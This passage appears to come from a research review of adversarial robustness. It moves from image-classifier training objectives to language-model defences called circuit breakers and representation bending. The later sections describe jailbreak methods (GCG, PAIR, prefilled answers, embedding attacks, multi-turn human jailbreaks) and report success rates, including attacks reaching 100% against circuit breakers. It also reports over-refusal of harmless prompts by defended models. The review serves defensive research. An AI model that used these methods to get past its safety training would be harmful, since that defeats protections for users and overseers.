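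A failed PGD attack is a likelier explanation for the lower accuracy under FGSM than Ghosh and colleagues' view that unseen attacks remain a challenge. When a single-step attack beats an iterative one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking. Their undefended network also kept 15.59% accuracy under PGD, whereas Mustafa and colleagues measured 0.01% for an undefended network at the same perturbation limit. The comparison with other defences is of little help because it mixes networks of different sizes. Ghosh and colleagues don't report results under AutoAttack or a new norm.

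*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Nayyem and Rakin, 2024) combines a contrastive loss with a margin term on CIFAR-100. Its main claim also rests only on FGSM, a single-step attack, so the gain could come from either robustness or gradient masking.

### Putting the contrastive term into the attack

The strongest result for a contrastive loss comes from WSCAT, by Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*. Mao and colleagues had left the triplet term out of their training attack, but Zhang and colleagues put the contrastive loss on both sides of the min-max problem. Their training attack solves

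$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x)\,\|\,C(x')\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{con}}(z',z),$$

where $C(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and KL measures how far the attack has shifted them. The weight update then minimises the same quantity together with the cross-entropy on clean images. The positives in $L_{\text{con}}$ are the images that the current classifier puts in the same class as $x$, so the term needs no labels and changes as the classifier improves.

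The contrastive term was added because an ordinary attack may stop once it has disturbed enough features to change the network's answer. The network then keeps relying on the undisturbed features, which still predict the label but which another attack could change. The contrastive term rewards the attack for moving the representation away from those of all images in the predicted class, which should disturb more of these features at once. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their attack moved representations further from the clean ones, as measured by similarity, than a TRADES attack did.

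They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. A separately trained classifier predicted the other labels. The closest existing method is RST, which also trains on predicted labels but has no contrastive term. The table gives accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 73.22% | 46.10% | 42.94% |
| WSCAT, labels guessed as in RST | 76.65% | 53.75% | 48.00% |
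| WSCAT, clean original as the only positive | 80.72% | 54.58% | 51.20% |
| WSCAT, full method | 80.93% | 58.52% | 52.23% |

The full method beat RST by 9.3 points under AutoAttack. Better label guesses account for 4.2 of those points, since the method scored 48.00% when it guessed labels the way RST does. The remaining 5.1 points are the best estimate of the contrastive training's contribution. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 labels, the corresponding gain was 2.1 points.

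Losses of this kind need to be tested with AutoAttack because PGD can overstate their benefit. Using the classifier's predictions to choose positives, instead of only the clean original, raised accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.0 under AutoAttack, though that smaller gain is still larger than the spread between runs. The full method's accuracy was 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about twice the drop for RST.

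WSCAT's AutoAttack result covers new attack algorithms within the training threat model. Zhang and colleagues report no test under an unseen norm, and their theory gives no reason to expect protection there. They define a robust feature as one that is stable within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so a network could learn only such features and still depend on features that a warp or a concentrated $\ell_2$ change can alter. Scarce labels also limit the comparison, because RST and WSCAT both start far below what adversarial training achieves with a fully labelled dataset and extra images.

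*Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between input features and internal representations, and proposes aligning them during adversarial training. Its stated aim is to improve this trade-off, not to resist new kinds of attack.

Testing a second norm is not difficult. *Generalist++* (2025), which studies trade-offs in adversarial training rather than contrastive losses, runs AutoAttack under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. It also reports "union" robustness, but defines it as the average of the two accuracies rather than the share of images classified correctly under both attacks.

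## Objectives designed for unseen attacks: perceptual distance and feature variation

Mao and colleagues designed their triplet loss to improve robustness to the training attack, and it improved robustness under new norms by about as much as under the training norm. Two later methods were explicitly designed to resist unseen attacks. Perceptual adversarial training limits the training attack by the distance between network activations rather than between pixels. Variation regularisation keeps the usual pixel limit and penalises how far a representation can move within it.

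Both methods greatly improved accuracy on some new kinds of attack, but that accuracy had been very low to begin with, and the methods usually reduced accuracy on clean inputs. On the broadest benchmark, every model did worse than random guessing on at least one attack, and a network trained with extra data against attacks from a single norm had a better average score than either method.

### A perceptual limit on the attack

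Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a classifier should resist every change too small for a person to notice. Pixel norms describe this set of changes badly, because slightly warping an image can change many pixel values a lot while the picture looks the same. Human perceptual distance cannot be computed exactly, so Laidlaw et al. approximate it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing measure based on the activations of an image network.

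At layer $l$, such a network has a grid of $w_l \times h_l$ positions with a vector of activations at each. LPIPS scales every one of these vectors to length 1. If $\hat a_l(x)$ stands for the scaled activations, then

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat a_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\,\dots,\,\frac{\hat a_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

The square roots stop layers with many positions from dominating the distance.

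To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an attacked one in quick succession and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 1,000 answers for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with the early image network AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different".

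Training then solves the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with a new set of allowed images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x',x)\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\right].$$

The loss $L$ is ordinary cross-entropy. The distance between representations only determines which images the attack may use, and the loss never penalises it. Perceptual adversarial training is therefore not a representation-space objective in the strict sense.

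Laidlaw and colleagues tried measuring LPIPS with a fixed AlexNet and with the activations of the classifier being trained. In the second version, the set of allowed images changes as the classifier's weights change.

### The attack and the training loop

PGD is awkward to use here because projecting an image back into the LPIPS limit is itself a hard optimisation problem. The training attack, Fast-LPA, uses a penalty instead. It maximises

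$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(x')-z_y(x')\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x',x)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The first part is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. One training step runs as follows:

1. Add slight random noise to each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the expression above and scale it to length 1.
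3. Take a small trial step along the gradient and measure the LPIPS distance it covers. Use this to set the size of the real step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ten iterations in all, raising $\lambda$ to 10 and shrinking the step towards a tenth of $\epsilon$.
5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the attacked images.

Two details of this loop affect the results. First, Laidlaw and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly. In the version that uses the classifier's own activations, attacking every image instead raised accuracy against a combination of four attacks from 21.9% to 26.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%. Second, Fast-LPA skips the final projection to save time, so some of its images lie outside the stated limit.

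### Accuracy on new kinds of attack

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks that are all ResNet-50s. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks both use AutoAttack, with norm limits of 8/255 and 1 respectively. The warping attack is StAdv, which shifts pixels by small distances, and the recolouring attack is ReColorAdv. The last column gives the share of images on which all four attacks failed.

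| Training attack | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| All four attacks, maximum loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
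| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training on a single norm gave almost no protection against warping, which explains most of the low scores in the last column. Perceptual training with the classifier's own activations did as well on the combination as training on all four attacks, in a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version did better still, but it was 15 percentage points less accurate than the $\ell_\infty$-trained network on clean images and 20 points less accurate under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

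On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues added a fifth attack, which changes JPEG coefficients. Perceptual training with the classifier's own activations gave 32.5% accuracy against the combination of all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training and 0.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training. Clean accuracy was 72.6% for perceptual training, 75.3% for $\ell_2$ training and 81.7% for $\ell_\infty$ training.

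### How new the attacks really were

These attacks were absent from training, but the images they produce were not necessarily outside the training threat model. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) argue in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS limit already contains a large portion of the other threat models. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support this objection. Nearly all the images vulnerable to $\ell_2$ or warping attacks were also vulnerable to a perceptual attack. The CIFAR-10 test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, measured with AlexNet, which is only slightly above the training limit of 1.

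Much of the gain comes from training on a larger set of perturbations. When Laidlaw and colleagues projected the training images back inside the limit, the own-activations version's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8% on the combination of four attacks, and from 46.4% to 17.9% under warping. Reducing the limit for the AlexNet version from 1 to 0.7 lowered its accuracy on the combination from 27.8% to 16.7%.

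A similar experiment explains why perceptual training beat the networks trained specifically on warping (53.9%) and on recolouring (65.0%) in the table. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit for those attacks during training, the networks reached 76.1% and 81.2%, well above perceptual training.

The method also fails inside its own threat model. The full version of the perceptual attack, LPA, tries five values of $\lambda$ and takes more steps than Fast-LPA. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, half the limit used in training, LPA reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. On the ImageNet subset, the best perceptually trained network had 2.4% accuracy. Some of the changes were noticeable, since 27% of people called the attacked image different at this limit, compared with 4.1% for pairs of identical images. Even so, the training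 attack clearly failed to find most of the harmful images it was meant to find.

### Variation and the bound

Dai and colleagues keep the training threat model fixed and ask how much the loss can grow when an attack falls outside it. Let $S(x)$ be the set of attacked images allowed in training and $T(x)$ the set available to the real attacker. They call the attack unforeseen only if $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "unseen", but it rules out test attacks weaker than the training attack.

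The variation of a representation $h$ over a threat model $N$ is the greatest distance between the representations of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2.$$

Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the expected loss under the worst perturbation in each set. If the later layers stretch distances by at most a factor $\sigma$, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the output, then

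$$L_T-L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the extra loss is at most the difference in loss between an image in $T(x)$ and one in $S(x)$. That difference is at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between the two images' representations. Both images belong to $T(x)$, so this distance cannot exceed the greatest such distance between any two images in $T(x)$.

The defender cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing the attack. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ and

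$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every representation $h$ that the chosen type of network can produce. The bound then becomes $L_T-L_S\le\rho\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$, and training can reduce the right-hand side using only the known attack.

The argument depends on whether $s$ exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear representations $h(x)=Wx+b$ under $\ell_p$ attacks, provided that the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of $W$ is limited. They also show that $s$ does not exist when $S(x)$ contains only the clean image, because the variation over $S$ is then zero for every network, while the variation over $T$ can be anything.

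The same problem can arise when training does include attacks. A network could compute one constant vector throughout $S(x)$ and a different vector just outside it. Its variation over $S$ would be zero but its variation over $T$ would not, so no function $s$ with $s(0)=0$ could bound the variation over $T$ in terms of the variation over $S$. The bound therefore cannot guarantee protection for networks flexible enough to behave this way, and it helps only if ordinary training tends to avoid such solutions.

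Dai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 networks for each training norm. They plotted variation under the training attack against variation under a stronger one, and all the points fell below a straight line of modest slope. This is encouraging, but the line may not hold for other networks that adversarial training could produce.

### Where the bound is loose

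The general bound can be very loose, even for a linear representation. If the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ limit doubles, a linear map exactly doubles the variation, but the slope in Dai and colleagues' proof is at least $2\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, or about 111 for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound also allows for extra loss when $T=S$, although the true gap is then zero.

For real networks, Dai and colleagues used their fitted lines to predict the loss under stronger attacks. After training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, a standard network had a predicted loss of 12.85 at 16/255 and a measured loss of 2.44. With the variation penalty, the predicted loss was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. Both predictions exceed $\ln 10\approx2.30$, the cross-entropy of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability, so neither rules out a useless classifier. In an $\ell_2$ experiment,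 a regularised network's measured loss of 1.51 exceeded the predicted 1.16, so the fitted line is an estimate and not a reliable upper bound.

Loss is also a poor guide to whether the variation penalty improves robustness, and accuracy under attack is a better one. Variation depends on the scale of the representation, so a network can reduce it by shrinking all its class scores. This makes wrong answers less confident, which lowers their cross-entropy without correcting them.

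### The variation penalty in training

The training objective for one image is

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2.$$

In the main experiments, $h$ is the vector of class scores. To compute the penalty, Dai and colleagues start two copies of the image at random points in the allowed set and use PGD to move their representations as far apart as possible. The variation penalty thus searches directly for images that change the class scores, whereas adversarial logit pairing reuses the attacked copy found by the cross-entropy attack.

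The extra search can make training take three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Using a single step for both searches kept most of the gain with $\ell_2$ attacks but worked poorly with $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with and without the penalty. The training limits are 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. An image counts as correct under a stronger attack only if the model also classifies it correctly under the training attack. The last column combines all of these attacks with recolouring.

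| Network, training attack | $\lambda$ | Clean | Training attack | $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | Warping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
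| Wide network, $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Wide network, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty barely changed accuracy under the training attack, so a general increase in robustness does not fully explain the gains on stronger attacks. These gains were largest for warping. With $\ell_\infty$ training, the penalty barely changed robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. The recolouring attack caused no errors beyond those caused by the $\ell_\infty$ training attack, so it was not a new test for those networks. Three repeated runs on ResNet-18 gave similar results.

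The highest penalty was a poor tradeoff for the wide network. At $\lambda=0.3$, clean accuracy was 83.47% and accuracy on the full combination was 9.81%. Increasing $\lambda$ to 0.7 raised accuracy on the combination by another 4.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 10.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains on the combination were at most 2.7 points.

Dai and colleagues tested the norm attacks with AutoAttack and found no sign of serious gradient masking. For the ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, accuracy at the perturbation limit used in training was 51.56% against AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone and 48.84% after adding its other three attacks. They did not similarly check the warping results with several algorithms, which is a gap in the evidence because the largest improvement, 33.6 points, was against warping.

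Training ResNet-18 on every attack in the test still worked much better. That network kept 27.23% accuracy on the full combination and 77.81% on clean images. The penalised networks kept 11.27% and 10.58% on the same test, without also having to withstand the training attack.

Dai and colleagues also combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training. With an AlexNet limit of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy on Laidlaw and colleagues' four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. With a limit of 1, it raised accuracy on the four attacks only from 27.8% to 28.8%. The penalty seems to provide much of the benefit of a larger training limit, and adds little once the limit is large. However, at the larger limit it raised accuracy against the full LPA attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

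The penalty can also compensate for a weak training attack. A network trained on recolouring had 86.62% accuracy under ten steps of that attack but only 39.11% under 100 steps. Adding the penalty during training raised accuracy under 100 steps to 72.92%.

### Benchmarks with many attacks

Laidlaw et al. and Dai et al. each chose the attacks for their own main tests, so broader benchmarks are a useful check. Kang et al. designed four new attacks for ImageNet-UA, their framework for ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the defences available in 2019, even those with good $\ell_\infty$ results, gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks.

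*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the widest comparison that includes both perceptual training and the variation penalty. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types include three norms, warping, recolouring, elastic distortion, two JPEG attacks and perceptual attacks. No model had trained on all of these types. The evaluation was independent for perceptual training but not for the variation penalty, because Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal worked on both the penalty and the benchmark.

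The benchmark scores a model on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. It ranks models by their average score and, separately, by their lowest. Even the lowest score is a lenient measure, because different attacks may fool a model on different images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
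| Three norms, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 | below 2.47 |
| $\ell_2$ only, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 | below 2.47 |
| Three norms, no extra data | 81.45% | 63.54 | below 2.47 |
| Perceptual training with variation penalty | 72.47% | 4th to 6th place | 3.30 |
| Perceptual training | 71.58% | 4th to 6th place | 3.04 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.14% | 4th to 6th place | 2.47 |

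The methods designed for unseen attacks lead on the lowest score, but the lead has little practical value. A score of 3.30 means some attack leaves the model with less than 3.3% accuracy, while random guessing would give 10%. Adversarial training with a single norm and a million synthetic images did better on average than perceptual training, and its clean accuracy was about 20 points higher. The models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

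Jin and Rinard's manifold regularisation is a representation-space objective that uses no adversarial training. It adds a random perturbation to one copy of an image and subtracts the same perturbation from a second copy. The training term penalises differences between the two copies in the network's output and in which internal units are active. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, its accuracy on the combination of four attacks was 21.2%, close to that of perceptual training with the classifier's own activations, but its clean accuracy was 10 points lower than that method's.

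Spatial attacks were the hardest for these models. The best average score on elastic distortion was 38.48, from a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with TRADES-style training or a closely related method. On StAdv warping, Laidlaw and colleagues' model had the best score, 50.35.

### Larger models, more data and later fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also varied model size, data and training length separately, using perceptual adversarial training. The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher clean accuracy and better scores than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The larger networks may have overfit to the attacks used in training, although the experiment does not establish this as the cause.

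Adding a million synthetic images to ResNet-18 training improved clean accuracy and raised the average score to 69.14, while the lowest score stayed about the same. Dai and colleagues call this average the best so far, but they used weaker attacks in this experiment than on the leaderboard and note that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Longer training improved the average but made the model less robust to elastic distortion, which reduced the lowest score.

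Scale and data have helped much more when the attack's norm is known. The 2023 benchmark predates the current RobustBench leader, so its results don't show how that network would perform on all 180 attacks.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a more recent paper from the same group, describes a defender who trains a model against an initial attack, deploys it, and fine-tunes it as new attacks appear. The initial training therefore no longer has to cover every future attack. At each update, the defender may train on the newest attack, a random known attack, or whichever known attack causes the highest loss on an image.

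Fine-tuning on a new attack can destroy robustness to an earlier one. The 2025 paper therefore adds a term that limits how far attacks can move the class scores, and argues theoretically that this helps balance performance across attacks. The term builds on variation regularisation but has a different role, because an attack is no longer unseen once fine-tuning includes it. The initial model therefore has to withstand a new attack unaided only until the next update.

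## Circuit breakers and representation bending in language models

Circuit breakers, a defence for language models, don't need a training attack, unlike perceptual training and variation regularisation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models so that harmful text no longer produced its original representations. The average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on one model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on the other. Later testers with stronger attacks obtained harmful answers to between 52% and 100% of their requests.

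### Sorting text by content

A jailbreak prompt may share almost no words with the plain request behind it, so the defender lacks the nearby clean original that image defences use for comparison. But the defender's task is easier in another way, because a language model only has to avoid giving a harmful answer, even if it outputs gibberish, whereas a classifier under attack must still give the right label.

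Zou and colleagues therefore sorted their training text into two sets by content, which did not require pairing clean and attacked inputs. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, the retain set also contains refusals.

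Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text $x$, and $h(x)$ the representation in the model being trained. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\; \cos(h(x_s),h_0(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\|h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\|_2.$$

The first term falls as the harmful text's representation turns away from its old direction. It reaches zero when the two are perpendicular, and the maximum stops training from turning the vector any further. The cosine ignores length, so the network cannot lower this term by enlarging the vector. The second term discourages changes in the direction or length of harmless text's representations. It has the same form as the penalties that pull an attacked image's representation towards that of the clean original, but those compare two inputs to one model, while this term compares two versions of a model on the same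 input.

At step $t$ of $T$, the loss weights are $c_s = \alpha(1-t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$, so training starts with only the term for harmful data and ends with both terms weighted equally.

Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU, and changed only layers 0 to 20, through small add-on weight matrices. The later layers did not change, so they received vectors unlike those they had been trained to process. This probably explains why a model with circuit breakers often produces gibberish partway through a harmful answer instead of a polite refusal.

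### The argument for covering unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic". They argue that the model must represent harmful content to write a harmful answer, however the attacker words the prompt. If training disrupts that representation, the defender doesn't need to know the prompt in advance. A long answer also gives the defence many chances to work, because the attack has to keep the model producing harmful content at every step.

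The loss is computed only on the training texts, and the weak point is the assumption that disrupting their representations also disrupts those of every other harmful text. Zou and colleagues tested this assumption by training a separate Llama-3 model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests from its own category well, but its resistance to requests from other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

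The two terms also have opposite aims, so the network has to learn which texts to disrupt and which to leave alone. In effect, it learns a classifier, and an attacker can look for harmful text that this classifier treats as harmless. An experiment by Zou and colleagues with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, supports this view. They trained probes on the same data and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a word as harmful. Across five test settings, attacks succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama-3 with the better probe, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% with circuit breakers. They caution that the attacker in this test did not know about the probe.

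Zou and colleagues also used some attacks in developing circuit breakers, choosing the training settings with fixed attack prompts from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

### Original results by attack

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. A language model judged the answers, and Zou and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
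|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
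| Activation steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

AutoDAN, TAP, PAIR and GCG are automated methods for producing jailbreak prompts. The last three attacks in the table require more access than an ordinary chat window gives, because the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer, its input vectors or changes to its activations. The original Llama-3 resisted most of the text attacks fairly well but failed against these three, where circuit breakers made the largest difference.

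The models lost little ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Across six knowledge and reasoning tests, Mistral's average stayed at 65.4 and Llama-3's fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral refused 3.4% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.0%, and Llama-3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues also trained Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. Every attack in the table had a 0% success rate against Cygnet except the embedding attack, which succeeded 7.9% of the time.

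The method also worked in two other settings. Zou and colleagues attacked a model that accepts images, using 1,000 steps of PGD at a limit of 32/255. Circuit breakers reduced the share of 133 harmful requests that succeeded from 91.0% to 14.3%. Zou and colleagues note that the method doesn't defend image classifiers against attacks that merely change a class label, because no label is harmful in itself. In a model that can call software functions, circuit breakers reduced compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the attacker forced the model to begin the call.

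None of these attacks specifically targeted the circuit-breaker loss. They were new to the model, but they were not adaptive.

### Representation bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, keep the division into harmful and harmless text but change how the loss treats each. Let $v_s = h(x_s)-h_0(x_s)$ now be the shift in the representation of a safe text, which may be a refusal of a harmful request, and let $v_u$ be the same shift for an unsafe text. Their method, RepBend, minimises

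$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\|v_u\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps safe representations close to their original values, as in circuit breakers. The second rewards moving harmful representations away from their original values in any direction. In the third, $A_u$ is a set of representations of texts that contain harmful requests, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. Raising this average should make the model respond to all such requests consistently, ideally with a refusal. The last term keeps the model's word probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

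Training can keep lowering the second term indefinitely just by lengthening the harmful representations, as with the prototype conformity loss for images. In a language model, lengthening a vector may achieve little, because each layer rescales its input before using it. RepBend therefore depends on its other terms and on stopping after a few hundred steps. Yousefpour and colleagues found that removing the third term made Llama-3 much less safe, and that results were sometimes sensitive to the weights of the terms. A later defence extends these methods with a triplet loss.

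RepBend's training data also includes jailbreak prompts, so the model has already seen some jailbreaks before testing. These prompts come from fixed collections rather than a search for new attacks against the current model during training. Yousefpour and colleagues treat one of their eight tests as similar to the training data and the other seven as unseen.

The table compares RepBend with the original models and with the circuit-breaker models that Zou and colleagues released. The first two columns of figures give average attack success rates over five black-box and three white-box tests, respectively. The third gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, and the last gives the average score over eight capability tests.

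| Model | Black-box attacks | White-box attacks | Harmless prompts answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 46.5% | 84.2% | 100.0% | 59.2 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 11.4% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 58.9 |
| Mistral, RepBend | 3.5% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 57.7 |
| Llama-3, original | 14.1% | 67.2% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3, circuit breakers | 6.6% | 10.2% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| Llama-3, RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

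RepBend was safer than circuit breakers on average and refused fewer harmless prompts, with a small loss in ability. The released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model failed to answer nearly half of the harmless prompts, a side effect that the original tests had understated. It answered 85.8% on XSTest, another over-refusal test, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their retain set.

One figure in the comparison looks doubtful. Yousefpour and colleagues report the same 13.44% success rate for plain HarmBench requests on both released circuit-breaker models. These are different networks, and Zou and colleagues had measured 4.9% and 1.2%. An error here would not change the order of the averages.

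Acting on representations seems to matter mainly for white-box attacks. Yousefpour and colleagues also tested NPO, an unlearning method whose loss acts only on outputs. NPO did better than RepBend on black-box attacks, with average attack success rates of 1.2% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama-3, but much worse on white-box attacks, with rates of 13.6% and 26.5%. Its black-box robustness came with a loss of helpfulness, as the Llama-3 version answered only 43.2% of the harmless prompts.

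RepBend's low average success rates for white-box attacks depend on the choice of attacks. The embedding attack in the main tests succeeded on 2.5% of requests for Mistral and 3.3% for Llama-3. In an appendix, Yousefpour and colleagues report a different attack on the input vectors that succeeded on 23.8% of HarmBench requests for Mistral and 39.1% for Llama-3. They also found that fine-tuning on unsafe data restored the harmful behaviour.

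### Stronger tests of circuit breakers

Three groups tested circuit breakers with attacks that Zou and colleagues had not tried. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger embedding attack. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to try to jailbreak the models through multi-turn conversations. *The Attacker Moves Second* used reinforcement learning to train an automated attack that improves its prompts from feedback on how well they work.

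| Tester | Model | Attacker's access | Success rate | Earlier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and Geisler | Mistral | Weights and input vectors | 100% | 15.7%, original embedding attack |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Llama-3 | Weights and input vectors | 100% | 9.6%, original embedding attack |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3 | Chat over several turns | 51.7% | 8.3%, six automated attacks combined |
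| Li and colleagues | Cygnet | Chat over several turns | 70.4% | 0%, original text attacks |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Circuit breakers | Text prompts with feedback | 100% | – |

Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original embedding result because the attack had no size limit yet fell far short of 100% success. This is a familiar warning sign in image classifiers, though they cautioned that it might not carry over to language models. A few simple changes to the attack, without any tuning, confirmed their doubts.

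Part of the increase came from a change in scoring. With one answer per request, the stronger attack succeeded 57.2% of the time on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. The 100% figures come from generating 20 answers to each request and counting the attack as successful if any was harmful. This rule is reasonable for an attacker who can try again, but it is more lenient than the one used for the original 15.7% and 9.6%.

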